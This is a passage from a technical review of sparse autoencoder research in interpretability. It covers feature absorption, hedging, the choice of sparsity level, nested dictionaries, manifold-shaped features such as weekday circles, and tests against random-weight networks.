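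Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several autoencoders and initialized a new autoencoder with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents. The method requires training several autoencoders to obtain one.

### Which results conflict

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds falls as dictionaries grow, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that latents persist in larger dictionaries. Both findings can be true. About 2,900 directions from a dictionary of 4,096 latents persist, and they make up roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. The other 98% could differ from seed to seed without affecting Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's result.

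Leask and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to contain more combinations, but according to the atomic theory, combinations break up once a dictionary is large enough and has enough active latents. In the GPT-2 autoencoders that Leask and colleagues trained, the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. Combinations should appear under these conditions according to the atomic theory. An "Einstein" latent, for example, might be a mixture of a separate Einstein feature and broader features for scientists and Germany. But the theory doesn't specify how many latents should be active in GPT-2, so its defenders could attribute any failed prediction to the wrong number of active latents.

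The effect of the number of active latents is harder to reconcile with the theory. If too few active latents produce arbitrary combinations, allowing more should lead runs with different seeds to learn more similar latents. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite for TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. This may be partly because TopK has to activate a fixed number of latents even on inputs with fewer features, and the surplus may be arbitrary. It can't be the whole explanation, because BatchTopK, which can vary the number from input to input, was just as unstable.

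Results also conflict on which design is more stable. TopK did better than the original design on Song and colleagues' artificial data but worse in both studies of real models. In the artificial test, TopK was set to the correct number of active latents, which nobody knows for a language model.

An experiment on a language model's residual stream could decide between these views by varying the dictionary size and the number of active latents separately, with several seeds and two text collections for each combination. If the atomic theory is right, all but the rarest latents should agree across seeds and texts at some settings, and general latents should remain alongside specific ones. Meta-SAEs should also no longer split latents such as "Einstein" into meaningful parts. If every setting instead leaves many common latents unstable, or larger dictionaries keep producing new combinations,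 the case for a canonical set would be much weaker. Until then, researchers can reasonably follow the advice in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) to report stability across seeds and present a dictionary as one valid approximation, not as the network's true features.

Even if every autoencoder found the same features, that would not show that the network computes with them, because they could reflect a pattern in the activations that no later layer uses. Researchers would also have to change the persistent latents during a run and compare the effects with those of changing equally common latents that do not persist. Gerasimov and colleagues' removal test does part of this, but it shows only that stable latents matter more as a group, not that each is a separate variable in the computation.

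## Does optimizing for sparsity recover features that are known in advance?

In a toy model, researchers know which features a sparse autoencoder should find because they choose the feature directions. They also decide how often each feature occurs, and they add up the directions of the active features to produce artificial activations. They then train an autoencoder on these activations and check whether it finds the chosen directions.

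Optimizing for sparsity can recover known features when they occur independently and the autoencoder has enough latents, with the right number active. But when features tend to occur together, as they do in language, a wrong dictionary often scores better than the true one.

### Colours and shapes

Suppose every picture shows one coloured shape, and there are three colours and three shapes. Each colour and each shape is a feature of size 1, with its own direction at right angles to the others. The true dictionary has six latents, two of which are active for each picture. A dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations, such as "red triangle", has only one active. Both reconstruct every picture exactly, so optimizing for sparsity selects the nine combinations. The combination dictionary also has a lower L1 penalty. If all dictionary directions have length one, the penalty for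 a red triangle is 1.41, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 in the true dictionary.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature composition and argue that it gets worse as dictionaries grow. With ten colours and ten shapes, for example, the true dictionary has 20 latents, while a dictionary with one latent for each colour-shape combination has 100. An autoencoder therefore needs at least 100 latents to learn all the combinations this way.

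Minimizing description length also favors the combined dictionary here. With seven bits per value, a picture takes about 10 bits in the combined dictionary and about 18 in the true one.

The combined dictionary does worse on new pictures. If no training picture contained a red triangle, it has no latent for one, but the true dictionary can represent it with "red" and "triangle". A combined latent also has only one value, so it cannot represent a strong red together with a weak triangle. If the strengths of colours and shapes vary independently, the nine latents no longer reconstruct every picture exactly, and the true dictionary regains an advantage.

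Autoencoders can also split a single feature in two. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) points out that most designs allow latents to take only non-negative values, so a direction that runs from "male" to "female" needs a latent for each end. Its design keeps the values furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. In sentence pairs that differed by only one word, one of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

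### Absorption

Features in a hierarchy cause a different error. Suppose "starts with S" is active on 10% of tokens, and "short" is active on 2%, always together with "starts with S". With one latent for each feature, an average of 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 latents are active per token. The autoencoder can lower this average and keep the reconstruction exact by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and turning off the "starts with S" latent whenever "short" is active. The "starts with S" latent is then active on only 8% of tokens, so the average falls to 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.

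Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this error feature absorption and proved that the L1 penalty rewards every step towards it. Let δ be the share of the general feature's role that the specific latent has taken over, from 0 to 1. The penalty for the two latents is

0.08 + 0.02(2 − δ)

which falls steadily from 0.12 to 0.10 while the reconstruction stays perfect. Fixing the length of the dictionary directions at one does not prevent this, because full absorption then costs 0.108, which is still less than 0.12.

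After absorption, the general latent detects words that start with S, except "short". A researcher who looks only at the words that activate it will not notice the exception, because they all start with S.

In a toy model with four features and four latents, the autoencoder recovered every feature when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, absorption appeared in that pair but didn't affect the other two features. Absorption also appeared when the hierarchy wasn't strict. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both features were present.

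A general latent can also replace the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption, although here the dictionary keeps "fruit" and loses "apple" and "banana". They suppose that each specific direction is the general direction, of length one, plus a perpendicular part of length α. If k specific features are active and each active latent costs λ, separate latents cost λk and have no error. A single general latent costs λ plus an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

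λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active features and 0.33 for four. If only one feature is active, the general latent is never the better option. TopK autoencoders trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept both the general direction and specific ones, a mixture the formula doesn't cover.

### First letters in a language model

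A word's first letter is known in advance, so spelling can test feature recovery in a real language model. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then looked for the latent closest to each probe in public GemmaScope autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

One latent seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of these words it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. It was about five times as active, though, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

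Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than removing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, removing what remained of that latent had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the part of the "short" latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction to name the letter.

To measure how often this happens, they used a four-step procedure:

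1. Find the latents that detect a letter. There is usually one, but there may be more, as when separate latents respond to "L" and "l".
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are off but the probe correctly detects the letter.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter depends on each active latent.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the most influential latent has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.0.

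The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe classifies 1,000 tokens correctly and 30 are absorbed, the rate is 3%.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in wider and sparser autoencoders. It also occurred in TopK and L1 autoencoders for other models. No autoencoder matched the probes' F1 scores. The sparsest latents were usually right when active but missed many words, while the least sparse detected more words but produced more false positives.

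The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the general latent's role or the general latent is only weakened. The procedure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point the model has already moved information about the letter to a later token. Wider dictionaries may not be harmful in themselves, since in the tests of the atomic theory the general latent for "a" reappeared in very large dictionaries with more active latents.

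### Hedging

An autoencoder with too few latents makes a different mistake, which is to mix features that occur together into one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied an autoencoder with one latent and two features. Suppose "animal" is active alone on 30% of inputs and together with "bird" on another 10%. The latent should represent only "animal", which gives an average squared error of 0.10. But a latent made of 0.96 times "animal" plus 0.29 times "bird" has an error of 0.07, because it reconstructs birds better and other animals only slightly worse.

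The sparsity penalty cannot correct this, because the mixed latent is active on the same inputs as the pure one. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity. Features that only tend to occur together also mix, but a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty doesn't help.

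To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the features had their own latents. The old latents' directions did change more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present with 65,536.

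In one case, a single latent added to the dictionary came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use for such links. Making a dictionary smaller to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

### When too few latents are active

Even a dictionary of the right size can learn the wrong features if L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a toy model with 50 perpendicular features, random correlations between them, and an average of 11 active at a time. A BatchTopK autoencoder with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 18 it still recovered many of them, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features.

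The researchers then tested the correct dictionary with the same limit of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder. Training had found a wrong dictionary because it reconstructed better than the correct one.

A theorem in the paper explains why. Suppose a feature of strength 2 and a feature of strength 1 are both present, but the sparsity limit allows only the stronger one's latent to be active. The correct latent misses the weaker feature, for an error of 1. Tilting the latent towards the weaker feature by a tenth reduces the error to 0.63. When the stronger feature occurs without the weaker one, the tilt adds an error of only 0.04. For smaller tilts, the added error shrinks with the square of the tilt, but the reduction shrinks only in proportion to it, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error. If any input has more active features than the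 limit allows, small changes to the correct dictionary can therefore reduce its error, and training will move away from it.

The theorem assumes perpendicular features, the same directions for encoding and decoding, and no learned offsets, and it doesn't fully match the experiments. In the theorem, mixing in a positive amount of the missing feature always helps. In a smaller toy model, the trained autoencoders mixed in a negative amount when two features were negatively correlated, and nothing when they were unrelated. This is probably because these autoencoders had an offset, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. The latents then only need to correct for deviations from that average.

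This result undermines the usual practice of comparing autoencoder designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. Below the true L0, the correct dictionary has a higher error than one that mixes features, so a training method that found a model's real features would look worse than one that mixed them.

### A test for the right L0

When mixing puts a bit of the same feature into many latents, their directions become more alike, which may help researchers choose L0 for a language model. For example, two latents that each contain 0.3 of a shared feature have a cosine similarity of 0.09 if they are otherwise perpendicular. *Sparse but Wrong* therefore proposes measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary directions and looking for the L0 at which it is lowest. In the toy model, it was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value.

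Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B. In layer 5, similarity was high when L0 was very low, fell until L0 reached about 200, and then stayed nearly flat. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, probes that used a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Llama 3.2 1B gave a similar result. Most public autoencoders with a reported L0 have fewer than 100 active latents, so on this evidence many of them mix features.

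The test is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one, because the curve can be flat over a wide range. A single L0 may also be too low for some latents and too high for others, as seemed to happen at 750 in layer 12. The test assumes that the real features are close to perpendicular. If related features cluster, as Bricken and colleagues' latents did, the correct dictionary might not have the lowest similarity.

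Success at probing also does not prove that the features are correct. In GPT-2, a higher L0 made TopK latents less stable across seeds.

### Two hundred autoencoders with no full recovery

The concepts of absorption and hedging apply only when latents at least roughly match the features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a case in which most latents do not. The experiment followed a plan from Lionel Levine's research agenda on when autoencoders recover features and when they merge them.

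The toy model had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, and about eight were active at a time if none were nested. In nested pairs, one feature occurred only alongside the other. The plan was to vary the share of nested pairs, the strength of the L1 penalty and the size of the dictionary in 165 combinations. Plascencia trained 20 autoencoders in each of 10 combinations. The features counted as fully recovered only if each had its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Two features counted as merged only if a latent was very close to a mixture of them.

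None of the 200 autoencoders recovered all the features, and none contained a merge. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet the median similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the combination. On average, at most 3.6% of features had a match. The codes had 10 to 28 times as many active latents as they should have, though this counts even tiny values as active.

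Plascencia tried training for twice as long in one combination, and it made no difference. With a faster training method, another 3,300 autoencoders covered all 165 combinations, and again there were no full recoveries or merges. A third of these autoencoders had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features.

In theory, the best possible dictionary for two nested features merges them, with one latent for the general feature and one for the sum of the two. The trained autoencoders learned nothing like this, and the share of nested pairs had little effect. A proof about the best dictionary may therefore not apply to the dictionary that training finds.

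The experiment used one random set of directions and only the original ReLU design with an L1 penalty, which is now less common. Results can depend heavily on the design. Tang and colleagues built a toy model with 1,000 features, each active at most 1% of the time, in 768 dimensions. By the same 0.95 standard, the ReLU and JumpReLU designs recovered none of the features, while TopK recovered 85%.

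### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder contains several nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might consist of the first 128 latents, the next of the first 512, and so on. Each dictionary reconstructs the activation on its own, and training minimizes the sum of their errors.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the small dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in a larger one. If the "short" latent absorbed the "starts with S" feature, the "starts with S" latent would no longer fire on "short". The small dictionary would then have to reconstruct "short" without either latent, and its error would rise.

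The method rests on the assumption that general features belong in the small dictionaries, whose sizes the researcher chooses. In a toy model with a hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues found that it recovered general features that an ordinary autoencoder absorbed. They also found that, on a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the general latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

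*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes benchmark results in which Matryoshka autoencoders substantially reduced absorption, splitting and composition on Gemma 2 2B. These autoencoders reconstruct activations slightly less well, and nesting doesn't guarantee that different training runs will find the same features.

Nesting also brings back hedging, because the inner dictionaries are small. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They gave the inner dictionaries less weight in training so that the two errors would cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, an inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one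 beat both ordinary and equally weighted Matryoshka autoencoders on several measures. But the right weight depends on how often features occur together, so a single weight cannot cancel the errors for every feature.

### Choosing L0 and anchoring known features

Setting L0 correctly removes the mixing that a low limit causes, provided that the dictionary is also large enough. Finding the correct value currently requires training many autoencoders with different L0 values. Searching for it automatically during training worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The automatic search should start from a high L0, because in the toy model with 11 active features, an autoencoder that started at 20 and came down to 11 found the right features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered.

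Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards directions the researcher already knows, while the remaining latents learn the other features. On their toy model, anchoring raised TopK's recovery of the other features from 84.9% to 87.6%, and BatchTopK's from 84.8% to 89.4%. Recovery stayed at zero for the ReLU and JumpReLU designs.

The improvement was larger on CLIP, a model that represents images and text. The researchers treated the average activation for each of 1,000 image classes as the correct direction for that class and used 30 of these averages as anchors. The share of class directions that TopK recovered rose from 0% to 24%. But a class average is only a stand-in for a feature. The averages for similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, probably also have a lot in common, so the anchors may have contained information about the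 other class directions. Finding anchors in a language model would first require labelled examples.

### From toy models to language models

A failure in a toy model is stronger evidence than a success. Many of these toy models have features that are linear, sparse and perpendicular, which are ideal conditions for sparse autoencoders. If autoencoders still learn the wrong directions, those conditions don't guarantee the right ones. A success may depend on conditions that nobody can arrange in a language model, such as setting L0 to the known number of active features.

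Toy models cannot show how common each error is in a language model. Each error's frequency depends on how many features the model has, how often they occur together and how much their strengths vary, all of which are unknown. A researcher can make absorption frequent or rare in a toy model by changing these numbers.

The experiments on Gemma help fill this gap, but they rely on substitutes for known features. The word "short" starts with S, but the model might store that fact as part of the word instead of using a general feature for the letter. In that case, the latent for "short" would be correct. The removal experiment is evidence against this, because the model relied on the direction that also indicates S in other words. But it is a detailed study of one word, and spelling may not be typical of the features that researchers most want to find.

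All of these toy models also give each feature a single direction, so they can't show what an autoencoder does with a feature that has a different shape.

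## Are features single directions?

The days of the week can be arranged in order on a circle, which takes two dimensions, but they do not fit on a single direction. If they lay in order along a line, Monday and Sunday would be furthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. If each day had its own direction at right angles to the others, every pair of days would be the same distance apart and the order would be lost.

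A network could represent temperature along a single direction, with hotter days further along it. A readout along that direction can only rise or fall as temperature increases. With a threshold, it can detect "above 20 degrees" but not "mild", which lies between cold and hot. If temperatures lie along a curve instead, a linear readout can peak at mild temperatures. Researchers use "manifold" for a curve or curved surface along which a concept varies continuously.

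### Features that do not split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a feature with several dimensions is really several smaller features. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet either of these conditions:

- Separable: the parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
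- Mixture: on some inputs only a varies while b stays at zero, and these inputs do not overlap with the rest. Dog breeds are an example if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A full circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are not independent, because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. It is not a mixture either, because no part of the circle is straight. Real activations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the researchers measured how far a feature is from meeting them.

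The definition depends on how a feature's values are distributed. For example, four equally common seasons, evenly spaced around a circle, form the corners of a square. The coordinates along the square's sides are independent, so the seasons count as separable, even though they form a cycle just as the weekdays do. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't depend on how the network uses the feature.

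"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible features by grouping the latents of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and examining what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle in one group's reconstructions, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century in two others. These three groups ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 for irreducibility. The paper found few other interpretable examples and could not determine whether such features are rare or its method missed them.

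They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, changing only the position on the circle, with the rest of the activation set to its average, affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They concluded that the circle was the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. But GPT-2 also has the circles and answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly.

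Later work on Llama 3.1 8B qualifies that conclusion. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the model finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the model's internal result for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, it output "February". The circle of months represents the month in the question, and a circle for the answer appears several layers after the addition, so the model does not add by moving around the circle of months. This still doesn't support the view that features are single directions, because the sum itself is stored in circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

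### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, replace the linear representation hypothesis with a more general model, the additive mixture of manifolds:

activation = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

Each m is a point on a different manifold, and only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

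An autoencoder can represent a manifold in two main ways. In capture, the same small group of latents describes every point on the manifold by spanning the space that contains it. In tiling, each latent responds to only part of the manifold.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, with midnight at angle zero. Two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, describe every time exactly. Alternatively, eight latents could point at midnight, 3 a.m., 6 a.m. and so on, with only the one nearest the represented time active.

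| Code | L0 | Average squared error | What one active latent reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates | 2 | 0 | Not the time: the cosine is 0.5 at both 4 a.m. and 8 p.m. |
| Eight detectors, nearest one active | 1 | 0.05 | The time to within 90 minutes |
| Eight detectors, nearest two active | 2 | 0 | The time to within three hours |

The two coordinates are compact, but a researcher has to read them together. Most autoencoders also prohibit negative values, so they would need at least three latents to cover the circle, with two active at most times of day. Each detector is easy to label, but the code doesn't show that 3 a.m. comes between midnight and 6 a.m.

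Sparsity favours the detectors. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, the two coordinates have a loss of 2λ and the eight detectors, with one active, have a loss of λ + 0.05. The detectors have the lower loss when λ is above 0.05. With 16 detectors the error falls to 0.013, and each further doubling divides it by about four, so with enough latents tiling has the lower loss at any positive λ. Training can find such solutions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that autoencoders with an L1 penalty slightly reduced their total loss on a circle by tiling it with more latents.

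Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the latents barely overlap, for example when only the nearest detector is active. In dilution, several redundant latents are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. A diluted code for the time of day might use 40 latents with six active at once, which would be neither compact nor easy to read.

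They tested this on artificial activations with 128 dimensions. They made 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and formed each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 active at a time. With few active latents, unrelated manifolds shared latents. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents, and larger numbers led to dilution.

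The best value is surprisingly low. Four of these manifolds span ten or eleven dimensions on average, so four active latents cannot fully describe them. But groups of latents that tended to be active together matched the true manifolds most clearly when about 8 to 16 latents were active. The right sparsity therefore depends on whether a researcher wants the best small group of latents or the clearest grouping.

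### Curves in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues next examined layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where activations for colours formed a curved surface with hue running around it, and those for years formed a helix. They trained five types of autoencoder on this layer and measured how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. In the helix of years, some latents responded to the last digit and so were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

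Many tilings can describe the same curve, which may help explain why training with another seed produces different latents. When Bhalla and colleagues compared autoencoders, individual latents matched poorly, but the descriptions of particular manifolds agreed well.

A researcher can try to reassemble a manifold from its latents, but the latents' directions may not show which ones belong together. Latents that span the same circle can be perpendicular, and those on opposite sides of it point in opposite directions. In a check on colours, days and temperatures, cosine similarity failed to group the latents correctly. Statistics on which latents tended to be active together, or tended not to be, worked much better. The check covered only three latents for each concept, and the researchers consider such grouping unreliable when latents respond to several things.

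They also tested whether the curves affect the model's output. For temperature, they divided the range into bins, averaged the activations in each, and moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly and in the expected order. This shows that the path through neighbouring values affects the model's output. The test is weaker evidence for a smooth curve, because the steps between averages followed straight lines.

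### The geometry built into each autoencoder

An autoencoder's design limits the shapes its latents can detect. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what each common design assumes about the data.

ReLU and JumpReLU latents turn on at a flat boundary, so these designs assume that such a boundary can separate each concept from the others. TopK activates only the k latents with the largest values, so the region where each latent is active depends on the other latents and can have a more flexible shape. TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and, because k is the same for every input, that they all need the same number of latents.

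The researchers tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents detected a concept perfectly (an F1 score of 1) when a straight line could separate it from the others, but scored below about 0.5 when no line could. In a second test, five concepts had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only if the number of active latents exceeded the concept's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number to the concept.

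Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from learned reference points. It detected both kinds of concept perfectly in the two-dimensional test, but each activation in that test contained only one concept, and a language model's activations usually combine several. Bhalla and colleagues prove that reference points cannot separate manifolds that add together, so no one design suits every arrangement of concepts. If an activation contains both a time and a colour, each point has to represent a combination, such as "6 a.m. and red". Eight times and eight colours would then need 64 reference points, whereas 16 separate detectors would be enough.

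### Blocks instead of single latents

If the features are manifolds, an autoencoder could measure sparsity by counting active groups of latents instead of individual latents. Fel and colleagues do this with block-sparse featurizers, which divide the code into blocks of, for example, three coordinates and apply the TopK rule to whole blocks, ranked by magnitude. Coordinates within an active block can take any value, including negative ones. The block's magnitude shows how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which value the concept has.

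In the time-of-day example, a single block of two coordinates describes the whole circle, so only one block is active. Splitting the circle into detectors no longer makes the code sparser. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the coordinates must switch on and off together, because otherwise the block would separate into ordinary latents.

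Grouping latents into blocks also shortens the description of an activation. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 three-dimensional blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while specifying which 30 of 3,000 separate latents are active takes about 239. Both codes contain 30 active numbers. On DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest total description.

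They also revisited the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each of these neurons responds to a narrow range of orientations, and ordinary autoencoders likewise divide the orientations among many latents, but a single block covered all of them. Within that block, the activation traced a loop once as the curve turned through 360 degrees, with a weaker pattern that repeated every 180 degrees. This weaker pattern explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

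On artificial manifolds, the best-matching block reconstructed 93% to 97% of a manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for the best-matching latent of a TopK autoencoder. This comparison favours blocks, because no single latent can reconstruct a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, made the comparison fairer by grouping the autoencoder's latents after training. On 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved, blocks scored 0.77 out of 1, single latents 0.36 and grouped latents 0.60 to 0.65. When features tended to occur together, the blocks' score did not change, but the grouped latents' scores fell to between 0.41 and 0.59.

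Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some manifolds split across two blocks, even with exactly as many blocks as features. Making overlapping blocks compete during training raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. A three-dimensional block could also absorb up to three unrelated straight features. Using blocks of different sizes should prevent this, but every attempt to train them together failed, so researchers still have to choose one size for all features.

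### The defence of directions

Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that multidimensional features are compatible with linear representation. On this view, linearity requires that features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling, but a feature can have more than one dimension. Every point on a manifold lies on a ray from the origin, and that ray is a direction with a fixed meaning. A manifold is then a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, so a probe can still find a direction for a single point, such as "Tuesday" on a manifold of weekdays.

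A few of these directions are enough for many purposes. A monitor that flags messages sent around midnight needs only the midnight latent, and a clear label for that latent is more useful here than a pair of coordinates. Where more precision is needed, a larger dictionary can provide latents that each cover a narrower range.

However, the number of tiles grows quickly with the number of ways a concept can vary. Covering one angle in 45-degree steps takes eight latents, two independent angles take 64, and three take 512. Tiles are also less suitable for steering. Adding the 6 a.m. direction to an activation for midnight gives a point outside the circle, at the angle for 3 a.m. To move the time to 6 a.m., a researcher also has to remove the midnight direction, which requires knowing that the two latents belong together.

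Olah suggested using continuity to test whether a manifold is more than a collection of separate features. If a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, treating the weekdays as one feature is more natural. Engels and colleagues had found some evidence of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did.

### A ring or seven spokes

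Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the weekday circle is continuous and found seven separate states. They moved activations around the circle in equal steps near the start of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. The same steps near the end of the model produced smooth changes, as an earlier study had reported, but activations there affect the output almost directly. Smooth steering in a late layer is therefore weak evidence of a continuous feature.

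They reproduced the shift that Engels and colleagues had seen, but it was small. Clock times moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving "Wednesday" halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a separate direction for early and late changed the prediction by one to two hours.

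Sentences that left the day uncertain did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less certain. In ordinary web text, the words before a weekday shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

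For weekdays, these results favour one latent per day over a continuous angle. They do not show that the days are independent features, because they still share a plane and keep their order. Part of the step-like pattern came from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves, although some of it remained without them. Weekdays are also a hard case for continuity, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

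Colour would be a better test because there are real colours between blue and green. Two results together would make a strong case for manifolds. Texts about these intermediate colours would produce activations along a curve between blue and green, and moving an activation along that curve in an early layer would gradually change how the model described and compared colours. Moving along the curve should also work better than moving in a straight line from blue to green, which would pass through activations that the model may never produce. If activations instead clustered around the named colours and the output jumped from one to the next, a latent for each colour would be the better description. The answer could differ between concepts, and a method would then have to learn each feature's dimension from the data, which block-sparse featurizers cannot yet do.

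## Do features that pass these tests drive the network's behaviour?

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately and have latents with clear descriptions even if the network doesn't use those latents. To check such results, researchers run the same tests on a control that has no learned features. If the scores barely change, they are poor evidence that a method has found a network's features.

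### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For some versions, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. For others, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomized the rest, or used the model as it was before training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurred.

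They then scored automated descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder by how well each description identified the tokens that activated its latent. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction accuracy was also broadly similar for the two.

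Random networks may do this well because their input is already sparse. Suppose a word's embedding is x = Dz, a sum of a few directions. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The dictionary has changed but the code z has not, so an autoencoder could recover a sparse code that the network did nothing to create. In small experiments, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

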